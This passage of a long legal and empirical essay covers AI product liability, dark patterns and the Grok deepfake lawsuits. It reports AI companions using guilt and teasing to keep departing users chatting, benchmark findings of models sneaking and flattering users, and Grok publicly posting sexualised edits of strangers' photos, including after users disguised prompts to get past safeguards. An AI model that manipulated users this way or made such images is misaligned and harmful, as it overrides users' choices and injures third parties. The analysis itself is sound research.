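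To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, the publisher in *Rice* agreed that the court could assume it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders for hire. It settled in 1999, before a trial. No sensible AI company would concede as much, so *Rice* mainly helps a plaintiff who can show that the product gives practical instructions and has strong evidence that the company intended it to be used for crime. A chatbot that explains step by step how to commit a crime gives such instructions, but its maker can usually point to rules and filters meant to prevent those answers.

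*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) did not require proof of purpose. A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience sent a disc jockey around the city in a red car, announced where he was going, and gave cash to the first listener who reached him and met some condition. In July 1970, two teenagers raced each other to reach him, driving at up to 80 miles per hour. They forced Ronald Weirum's car off the road, killing him.

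California's Supreme Court upheld a $300,000 award to his family. Although the station had not told anyone to speed and presumably hoped that nobody would, it was foreseeable that young drivers would race for a prize that only the first to arrive could win, and the live bulletins added to the excitement. The court held that the drivers' recklessness did not excuse the station, because the contest had created the risk of that recklessness. It dismissed the free-speech defence in a few lines, reasoning that the First Amendment does not permit the infliction of injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

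The judges said their ruling would not make every advertiser liable, because a shop that announces a sale of scarce goods may attract careless drivers but doesn't broadcast a moving destination and urge people to get there first. Later California courts used this reasoning to limit *Weirum*. They rejected suits over a television film and an Ozzy Osbourne song that had allegedly led to violence or suicide, because neither had urged its audience to take any specific action in real time.

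*Weirum* is therefore the most useful of the three for a conversational product. Its test is what a reasonable company should have foreseen, as in defect law, and an incentive counts as part of the company's conduct. A chatbot that answers one person at a time and urges that person to act now is closer to the disc jockey than to the song. *Brandenburg* fits badly because a model has no purpose of its own that a court could call "directed to" anything, and its maker rarely wants the harm. But *Brandenburg* is still the best defence for a model that only argues for a dangerous idea at a user's request.

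The First Amendment defence is also in tension with Section 230. In its most direct form, the defence requires a company to say that the output is its own speech, but to use Section 230 the company has to say that someone else provided the information. A company may plead both in the alternative, and a social media company can consistently use both by presenting itself as an editor of other people's posts. But when a chatbot invents a false accusation or urges a user to drive faster, its maker cannot name another author.

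## Dark patterns and how their effect is measured

The courts in the speed-filter and social media cases had little evidence of how much a feature changed people's behavior. Interface researchers can measure such changes by giving similar people different versions of the same screen. Much of this work concerns dark patterns, which are designs that use deception, pressure or obstruction to get users to do what they would not otherwise choose. For example, a shopping site might slip a magazine subscription into a customer's basket.

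### What makes a pattern dark

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues defined them more narrowly as deceptive functions that designers build using their knowledge of human behaviour and that are not in the user's interest. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines them as designs that benefit a service by "coercing, steering, or deceiving" users into decisions they did not intend and that may harm them, so deception is no longer required.

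*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compared 19 definitions and found that some did not fit their own examples. Gray's list includes nagging, although a pop-up that keeps asking for permission deceives nobody. Brignull's "tricks" include buttons that make people feel guilty for refusing an offer, which users can see perfectly well. The review instead describes dark patterns by six properties, and a design may have several of them:

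- **Asymmetric:** the choice that suits the company is easier, as when accepting tracking takes one click and refusing it takes seven screens.
- **Restrictive:** the design removes a choice that users should have, such as cancelling online a subscription they bought online.
- **Disparate treatment:** the design puts one group at a disadvantage, as in a game where paying players skip the hard parts.
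- **Covert:** the design hides how it influences people, for example with a decoy option that makes another look cheap.
- **Deceptive:** the design creates a false belief, like a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero.
- **Information hiding:** the design conceals or delays facts that users need, such as a fee that appears only at the last step.

These properties alone are not enough to condemn a design. Even a sensible layout can be asymmetric, because almost any default makes one choice easier than another. The review therefore gives four grounds for objecting to a design: it harms the user, it harms society or the market, it defeats the aims of a regulation, or it undermines the user's autonomy.

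Counting dark patterns is easier than measuring their effects. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) recounts that Mathur's team searched 11,286 shopping sites and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of them, about 11 per cent. The search did not show how many shoppers bought something because of these patterns.

### Purpose and effect in the law

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The preamble covers practices that do this on purpose or in effect, so a regulator does not have to prove the designer's intent. But the article applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, which probably excludes a chatbot that answers one person in private. It also excludes practices that EU data-protection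 and consumer law already cover.

Under California's privacy law, consent obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The statute defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated with the "substantial effect" of undermining people's autonomy, decision-making or choice. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* groups this with the definitions that involve the designer's intent, presumably because of the word "designed". California's regulations have since clarified that intent is a factor but not decisive. A business that learns its interface impairs choice and doesn't change it may be using a dark pattern, even if it never meant to.

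Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is harder to satisfy. It bans an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
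- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The word "purposefully" applies to the technique, while the distortion can be an unintended effect. The company does not have to intend the harm either, according to the preamble. The wording leaves room for dispute when training has produced manipulative behavior in a model that nobody chose.

| Definition | Purpose or effect? | Required harm |
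|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues (2018) | Purpose | Against the user's interest |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Either | Impaired decision by the user |
| California privacy law | Substantial effect, with intent as a factor | Impaired choice by the user |
| DETOUR Act, a US Senate bill of 2019 | Either a purpose or a substantial effect | Impaired choice by the user |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Purposeful technique, unless subliminal, and distortion as objective or effect | Impaired decision, plus significant harm to anyone |

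Every rule in the table that allows proof by effect requires a comparison between designs. To show that someone took a decision "they would not otherwise have taken", a regulator has to say what that person would have done under another design.

### Signing up for a plan that few people wanted

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, by the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021). They recruited nearly 2,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population, for what looked like a survey about privacy. They told all participants that their answers showed unusual concern about privacy, then offered them a data protection and identity theft plan that was free at first, then either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. Participants believed the offer was real.

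The researchers randomly gave each person one of three designs:

- The neutral design let people accept or decline with one click.
- The mild design marked acceptance as recommended and put refusal behind a button for other options. People who went on to refuse had to state that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason.
- The aggressive design used the same obstacles. It then made people who still refused wait through several screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded final question.

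Strahilevitz later presented the results to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022). His slides give a second set of acceptance rates, calculated by treating people who quit the survey as having declined. The study measures the steering effect by acceptances rather than misuse.

| Design | Accepted | Accepted, with drop-outs counted as refusals | Steering effect | Steering effect with drop-outs |
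|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% | None, by definition | None, by definition |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 15 points | 14 points |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 31 points | 26 points |

The figures that include drop-outs are the better measure. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but leaving out drop-outs makes them differ if one design drives away the people most determined to refuse. The gap between 42 and 37 per cent implies that roughly one person in eight quit the aggressive version. With about 650 people per design, the margin of error on each effect is four or five points, so chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

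Of every 26 people who accepted under the mild design, about 11 would have accepted anyway and 15 would not, assuming the design deterred nobody who would otherwise have accepted. The experiment cannot show who belongs to which group.

Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design, a difference the average hides. Unlike the aggressive design, the mild one did not annoy people, so a company that tracked only complaints would have missed its effect. Tripling the monthly fee made little difference to acceptance. A second experiment, with more than 3,700 people, tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act at once did not work.

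A steering effect does not prove that a design is a dark pattern. A clearer explanation of the plan might also have raised acceptance by 15 points, and nobody would object to that. The objection to the mild design rests on the way it made refusal tiresome and embarrassing, and on the assumption that most of the people it swayed did not want the plan.

### Benchmarks for chatbots

A chatbot can pressure users through what it writes, without any button or menu. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts, partly with language models' help, to draw out six kinds of behaviour. These included favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend to keep the user talking, and "sneaking", which means changing the sense of a text while rewriting it. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models and had three other models judge the replies.

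On average, 48 per cent of the replies showed the behaviour the prompt was meant to draw out, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 to 61 per cent. Sneaking was the most common behaviour, at 79 per cent, and sycophancy, or dishonest agreement with the user, was the rarest, at 13 per cent. All 14 models are now old. The more lasting problem is that the prompts were adversarial and no users took part. The benchmark measures how readily a model produces these behaviours when prompted, so it cannot show how often ordinary users encounter them or whether they change what users do.

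One of the six categories, "harmful generation", records whether a model agrees to a harmful request, such as one for advice on committing a crime. That is not a dark pattern. On Davis's scale it is "allow", because the user asked and the model did not refuse. A regulator who read the overall average as a measure of manipulation would therefore be counting some models' permissiveness too. Leaving the category out lowers the average only to 47 per cent, but it matters more for some models. GPT-4o, for example, falls from 55 to 50 per cent.

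### When people like the manipulative answer

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about 11 short scenarios. Each scenario paired a manipulative reply with a neutral reply to the same question, the kind of comparison that *DarkBench* lacks. In one, a user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps to buy.

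Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons, or 83 per cent. Elsewhere the paper reports that they recognised it in an average of about 7.5 out of 11 scenarios, or 68 per cent. The higher figure may include people who saw the manipulation only after the interviewer explained what to look for.

Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 cases but still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of them, or 18 per cent. Some enjoyed flattery they knew was inflated. The preference was strongest in a scenario about material of undisclosed origin, in which the chatbot summarised a paywalled article. Ten of the 19 people who recognised the problem still preferred that reply. One of them said that the practice might be bad for society but that he personally preferred it.

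The sample is small and young, and the participants judged written examples instead of using a chatbot. Still, the paywall scenario resembles misuse more than a typical dark pattern does, because the user gets what he wants and someone else is harmed.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured behaviour directly, by looking at what happens when a user says goodbye to an app that offers friendship or romance with an AI character. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent included a farewell. Companies that earn money from advertisements or subscriptions have a reason to delay the user from leaving.

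The researchers first tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which promotes mental health, produced none. Companion apps can therefore let people leave without manipulating them, though the study could not establish whether the other companies had chosen these replies or the models had learned them in training.

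In an experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, after which they could stop or carry on. Jessie either wished them a peaceful day or gave one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. On average, people who got the neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages in that time.

In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to abandon the app. The table shows each reply's difference from the neutral version in both experiments.

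| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Change in intention to abandon the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at something more to say | 82 | 3.4 | −3 (not significant) |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 47 | 1.4 | +28 |
| Demands an answer | 39 | 1.2 | +15 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 27 | 0.8 | +2 (not significant) |
| Claims to need the user | 26 | 0.7 | +24 |

The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", caused no measurable backlash. As with the mild sign-up screen, customers' complaints are a poor guide to a design's effect. The paper's summary reports up to 14 times more engagement, but that ratio is large because people who got the neutral reply sent so few messages. The difference was about three messages, which gives a better sense of scale.

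The teasing reply made people more curious but did not make them expect more enjoyment, so fun was not the reason they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to go, and that many were just being polite to the software.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so those who stayed may not have wanted to leave. The neutral reply was a warm farewell, which may itself have helped end the conversation. People might have stayed longer after a flat "okay," which would shrink every effect in the table. The later experiment used a flatter reply but did not measure how long anyone stayed.

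The AI Act's ban probably does not cover a single reply of this kind, since 82 seconds of unwanted chat is not significant harm. The case would be stronger if an app did this every night to a lonely teenager who then lost sleep and friends. Proving that harm would take months of data, which a 15-minute experiment cannot provide.

Work from 2026 has moved towards longer conversations and more vulnerable people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes ImpactBench, a benchmark meant to assess what happens to the person as well as what the model writes. It also describes a simulation of more than 157,000 conversational turns that found safety failures linked to depression, addiction and suicide. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about assistants that manipulate customers by targeting their particular weaknesses. Simulated users let researchers study dangers they could not ethically expose real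 people to. But a simulated user's reaction is also a model's output, so it is weak evidence of a steering effect until someone has checked it against real people.

### Does the idea carry over to misuse?

Someone who wants to treat invitations to misuse as a kind of dark pattern could argue as follows:

1. If researchers randomly give people a design or its neutral version, a difference in behaviour shows what the design did.
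2. That is as true of misuse as of unwanted purchases.
3. A design that changes what people do overrides their own choice.
4. Overriding people's choice wrongs them.
5. So a design that invites misuse wrongs its users, just as a dark pattern does.

Premise 1 is sound if the two versions differ only in the disputed feature and the researchers count the people who drop out. Premise 2 is also sound, although misuse is harder to observe than signing up for a plan, which leaves a record. Fraudsters hide what they do and often complete the fraud outside the app.

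Premise 3 is false. Some of the menu app's 30 extra frauds per 10,000 recordings might come from people who already wanted to defraud someone but needed the app's help to write a convincing script. Others might come from people who had never thought of fraud until they saw the "relative in trouble" script and liked the idea. The app gave them a new wish, and they acted on it knowingly. The rest might come from people who pressed the wrong button and sent a recording they meant to delete, and only these people resemble the victims of a dark pattern.

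Creating a wish can arguably also interfere with choice, particularly when the user is young or the moment is badly chosen. But *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* notes that all marketing shapes what people want. A bakery that puts fresh bread in the window creates wishes without wronging anyone. To show that a new wish is not really the user's own, a critic has to point to something more, such as a false belief or pressure that the user would reject on reflection.

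The Snapchat speed filter may meet that condition. Users allegedly expected a reward for speeding. If there was no reward, they took a deadly risk because of a false belief that the design had encouraged. The boys in the car were also the ones who died. The dark-pattern account therefore fits fraud much less well than it fits misuse that harms the user.

Premise 4 is plausible, but in a fraud case it is about the wrong victim. The pensioner who lost $5,000 has the strongest complaint about the scam script. The review's second ground for objecting to a design, harm to society, does cover people other than the user. Its example is a game that rewards players for spamming their friends. The players may understand and accept that exchange, but if the objection is harm to others, it doesn't matter whether the game overrode the players' choice.

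The AI Act shows the same limit. Article 5(1)(a) counts harm to "another person", which seems to include fraud victims, but only when the system impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. A fraudster who picks the scam script is making an informed decision. The cloned voice does deceive the pensioner, so the ban might cover using it for the fraud. But that case would depend on the recording's effect on the listener, and it would apply equally to a recording from the open app, which has no script.

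Comparing a design with a neutral version can therefore measure its effect on misuse too, but the explanation of why dark patterns are wrong mostly does not apply to misuse. A steering effect of 30 frauds per 10,000 recordings means that the menu and script lead to more fraud than a neutral version would. To explain why that is wrong, a critic has to point to the victims' losses and to what the maker knew or could have changed, which are the concerns of defect law and inducement law.

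### Measuring an invitation to write fake reviews

Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on an AI product accused of inviting harm to others. A direct test with the voice-cloning apps would be indefensible because researchers would have to let users make fraudulent recordings. If the true rates were 20 and 50 frauds per 10,000 recordings, researchers would need about 6,100 recordings under each design for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. About 43 of the recordings across both designs would be fraudulent.

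A milder wrong would be easier to contain in a study. Fake reviews are one candidate, since nobody measured whether Rytr's template led people to write them. Researchers could build a writing assistant and ask adults to spend ten minutes using it to write text that would help a small online shop sell a kettle. Participants would not know that the shop was fictional. They could honestly write a product description, a list of common questions or an email to customers, or they could write a review by a customer who does not exist.

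Everyone would use the same model, and it would write a review for anyone who typed a request for one. The researchers would randomly assign three menus:

- The neutral menu offers templates for descriptions, questions and emails, and a blank box.
- The review menu adds a template called "Customer review".
- The labelled menu adds the same template with a note that it is for describing the writer's own experience.

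The outcome would be the share of people who submit at least one invented review. If the rate were 5 per cent with the neutral menu and 10 per cent with the review menu, the steering effect would be five percentage points, and a study with about 430 people per menu would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The labelled menu would show whether a label, which is easy to add, removes the effect.

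Afterwards the researchers would explain the deception, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did, and ask participants whether they wanted to withdraw what they had written. People who withdrew a review because they had not realised it was dishonest would look like victims of a dark pattern, while those who stood by it would have accepted an invitation to misuse the product. The researchers would need to interpret the answers cautiously, since people caught in a small dishonesty may claim they were confused.

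Participants might also treat the template as an instruction from the researchers, which would exaggerate its measured effect. The study would recruit paid volunteers rather than professional sellers of fake reviews, who may not need a template to give them the idea. So the result would show how the design affects ordinary people, not how much it adds to the trade in fake reviews.

The researchers would have to keep every review off real websites and exclude children. They also should not use the method for sexual images of real people or encouragement of self-harm, because making or reading such material can be harmful even if it never leaves the laboratory.

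A company could learn more by removing a suspect feature for a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups for a few weeks, with an independent monitor who can end the trial early. No customer would get a more dangerous product than before. The company should not test a suspect feature by adding it for a random half, because the people it might harm have not consented. The removal trial is defensible only while the company is unsure whether the feature does harm. Once it has good evidence of serious harm, it should remove the feature for everyone, even though that leaves no comparison group.

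## Defaults and presets, tested on Grok's image editing

Companies routinely change default settings and add or remove obstacles, and researchers have measured how some of these changes affect behaviour. Their results give a rough idea of what to expect from an AI product's settings. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is probably the best-documented case in which people blame such settings for large-scale misuse.

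### How strong are defaults?

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. If 30 per cent of people would choose an option unprompted, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60 per cent. Results varied widely, and in two studies the default backfired. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or felt that they already had the option.

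*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies of defaults, reminders, labels and similar techniques, and found an average effect of 0.43. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies is usually too high. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, adjusting for unpublished studies, and estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. In the example above, uptake would rise from 30 to about 48 per cent on the first estimate, but only to about 32 per cent on the second.

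*No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, the reply by Maier and colleagues, does not show that defaults are useless. Its average mixes defaults with weaker techniques, and Maier and colleagues noted that the effects varied so much that some nudges may well work. Some defaults have had large effects in ordinary life. When an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86 per cent of them participated, compared with 49 per cent of people hired the year before (Madrian and Shea, 2001). The dispute is a good reason to measure a particular default instead of assuming that it has the average effect.

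Pension enrollment also differs from misuse because an employee joins the plan by doing nothing, while a user who wants a fake nude has to find a photo and ask. Research on friction, which makes an action harder or slower, is therefore more relevant here.

### Warnings that made people stop

Twitter tested a prompt asking users to reconsider replies that its software had flagged as offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports that users cancelled 9 of every 100 prompted replies and revised another 22. People who saw the prompts posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than a randomly chosen control group.

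Prichard and colleagues (2022) built a decoy website that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography. They randomly showed some visitors a warning, for example that police can trace internet addresses. About 73 per cent of visitors who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 51 per cent of those who saw one. Matias (2019) found that posting the rules at the top of discussions on a Reddit science forum raised newcomers' compliance by about 8 percentage points.

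These measures steer people away from harmful behaviour, but only partly. Most people who saw Twitter's prompt posted their reply unchanged, and some visitors who left the decoy site may have looked elsewhere. Friction seems to work mainly on people who act on impulse or had not realised that anyone would object.

### The same devices in AI products

AI products have at least four settings that work in similar ways.

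| Setting | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter setting | Decides which requests or results the system blocks | The company, sometimes with a switch for the user |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user writes anything | The operator, and users usually cannot see it |
| Suggested prompt | Offers a ready-made request that the user can tap | The company writes it and the user can ignore it |
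| Named preset | Adds hidden instructions when the user picks a label | The company writes it and the user selects it |

A suggested prompt or a preset can act as a recommendation, the mechanism that Jachimowicz and colleagues found effective. A system prompt changes what the model does with a request, not what the user asks for, so an instruction to refuse less removes friction. Products also have a default for where the result goes. An image shown only on the user's screen can't humiliate anyone until someone decides to share it, a step that is skipped when the software posts the image publicly.

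### Grok's two features

xAI launched an image and video generator called Grok Imagine on 4 August 2025. One of its presets was "spicy". Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed for a woman suing as Jane Doe, quotes an xAI employee who wrote that the mode "can do nudity". It also cites a reporter who asked for pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, without asking for nudity, and received topless videos.

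The other feature worked inside X, the social network that Musk also owns. A user could tag Grok in a reply to someone's photo and describe a change, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly under the original. xAI first offered this to paying users, then opened it to everyone on 24 December 2025. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that people soon began typing instructions such as "Remove her clothes".

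After someone used Grok to put a bikini on a well-known picture of the actor Ben Affleck, Musk joined in and asked Grok to replace Affleck's head with his own. He called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). As reports spread that people were doing this to children, he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

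Users could type a request for an image in a reply on X without using the spicy mode preset, and the Jane Doe complaint dates the flood of sexual deepfakes there from the opening of the reply feature. Commentators often conflate the two features. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), for example, describes the spicy mode as having led to the flood. The spicy mode may have contributed less directly, by giving Grok a reputation for making such pictures.

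Grok's published instructions are also in dispute. The complaint quotes a system prompt telling the model that, unless instructed otherwise, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". This is strictly a default, since it applies when nobody has set a different rule. In January 2026, Ars Technica reported on another set of published safety instructions, which told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women and not to assume the worst without evidence. They also banned child sexual abuse material.

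Giving users the benefit of the doubt is sensible for many questions, since most people who ask about poisons are not planning a murder. It is a poor rule for editing a stranger's photo, because the person harmed by a wrong guess is not in the conversation. But the published files do not show which instructions governed the reply feature. The file with the "no restrictions" line is named after the "thinking" version of Grok 4.1, so the plaintiffs will have to show that it applied to image editing on X.

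On 8 January xAI began allowing only paying users to edit images in replies. Grok began answering requests, including requests to undress women, with a message that editing was "currently limited to paying subscribers" and a link to subscribe. A week later xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but this restriction applied only in some countries. The Jane Doe complaint alleges that it did nothing to stop the images in the United States.

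### Three million images

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 65 per cent were realistic sexualised images of people, which scales up to roughly 3 million in 11 days. Staff checked by hand the images that seemed to show children and counted 101 sexualised ones, which scales up to about 23,000. Fortune (2026) reports this as one sexualised image of a minor every 41 seconds.

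Sampling error could shift the larger figure by about 30,000 either way, which is small relative to the total. The estimate for children rests on 101 pictures, so the true number could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly.

CCDH's definition is a bigger problem, because it counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and CCDH did not examine the original photos or the requests. Some of the estimated 3 million sexualised images must therefore show people who edited their own pictures or who were already wearing a bikini, so the figure is not an estimate of victims.

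Other counts are lower. The New York Times, whose analysis the complaint cites, estimated that at least 41 per cent of 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The research group AI Forensics studied an earlier week, from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53 per cent of images showed people in minimal clothing and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). All three counts rely on software to judge the images and use different definitions, but in each of them a large share of the images were of this kind.

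### The lawsuits against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her allegations that Grok altered real photos of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI failed to remove the images after she complained. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reports that the judge denied her a restraining order and a preliminary injunction but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one.

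The two sides then fought over where her case should be heard. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there. In a filing listed in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), she called this "jurisdictional bullying". The New York judge ordered St. Clair's own case moved to Texas and in July refused to delay the move while she challenged it in a higher court, as Mealey's reports in *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

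The Jane Doe class action began on 23 January in California. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, explains that the first plaintiff had posted a fully clothed photo of herself and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version of it showing her in a revealing bikini. She says X refused to remove it, and that it stayed up for three days. The suit makes eleven legal claims, including product liability, negligence, public nuisance and defamation. It now has four plaintiffs, one of them a man.

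xAI tried to move this case to Texas too. It said that three of the plaintiffs had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. Goldman told KQED that in such disputes "the details of how the user interface appears matter a ton", so a default button may decide which court hears a case about defaults. In late September, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to transfer or pause the suit, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July he had let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

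Three Tennessee teenagers filed a separate class action on 16 March, alleging that people used Grok to turn their real photographs into child sexual abuse material. In their complaint, they blame the spicy mode and xAI's decision to reserve it for paying customers, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026). Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say some of the images came through other companies' apps that had licensed xAI's technology. In July, plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined, and the suit grew to include Stability AI, another maker of image models, according to Michigan Public (2026).

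The Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one photo taken when she was 11. She says he chose Grok because it "was less restrictive than other AI models". She also alleges that xAI reported only the original photo to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and did not respond when police asked for the generated images.

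In August a survivor of child abuse alleged in another suit that xAI had used Grok's abusive images to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. On 18 November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued over images that showed her in lingerie and removed her hijab. She alleges that when she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

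A British MP has also sued. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the claim in London's High Court as a test of whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

These American rulings concern location, timing and anonymity. They do not decide whether Grok's design was defective or whether xAI encouraged anyone, and the accounts of what Grok did to each plaintiff remain allegations.

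### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) calls the case one of the first of its kind. According to CNN and Tech Brew, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and alleges that Harwood opened several accounts and wrote "misleading prompts" to get around its "built-in safeguards". xAI also accuses him of a scheme to "weaponize" the tool, as quoted in PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

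xAI wants Harwood to cover its losses if his alleged victims sue the company. It points out that its rules expressly forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children. In 2026, it says, it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

These figures show that xAI enforces its rules against some users, but not how many abusers it missed. A high number of reports can mean diligent checking, a lot of abuse, or both. Harwood also allegedly disguised his requests to get past a safeguard, whereas around New Year people typed undisguised requests such as "Remove her clothes" under strangers' photos.

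### Regulators and Minnesota's law

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions but kept investigating (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It had found that some pornography on X was still visible to users who had not proved their age, and X fixed this. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports.

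Ofcom has not yet decided whether it has reasonable grounds to accuse X of breaking the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters, rather than any Ofcom finding, for the claim that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the subjects had not consented.

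The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The case was still undecided on 3 December, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that platforms should not be able to leave such features out of their assessments.

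In the United States, California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and 37 state attorneys general have signed a letter demanding that xAI act. In May, Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued the state on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 31 July and again on 4 September, a federal court refused to suspend the law.

The court wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. It also counted xAI's delay against it, reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes both passages in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Judge Donovan Frank issued the September ruling, and the US Justice Department had supported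 xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

xAI may still win that case. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is scathing about the company but argues that Minnesota's law is not narrowly tailored and so has real problems. A law that is too broad can violate the First Amendment even if the product that prompted it was badly designed.

### A safer Grok

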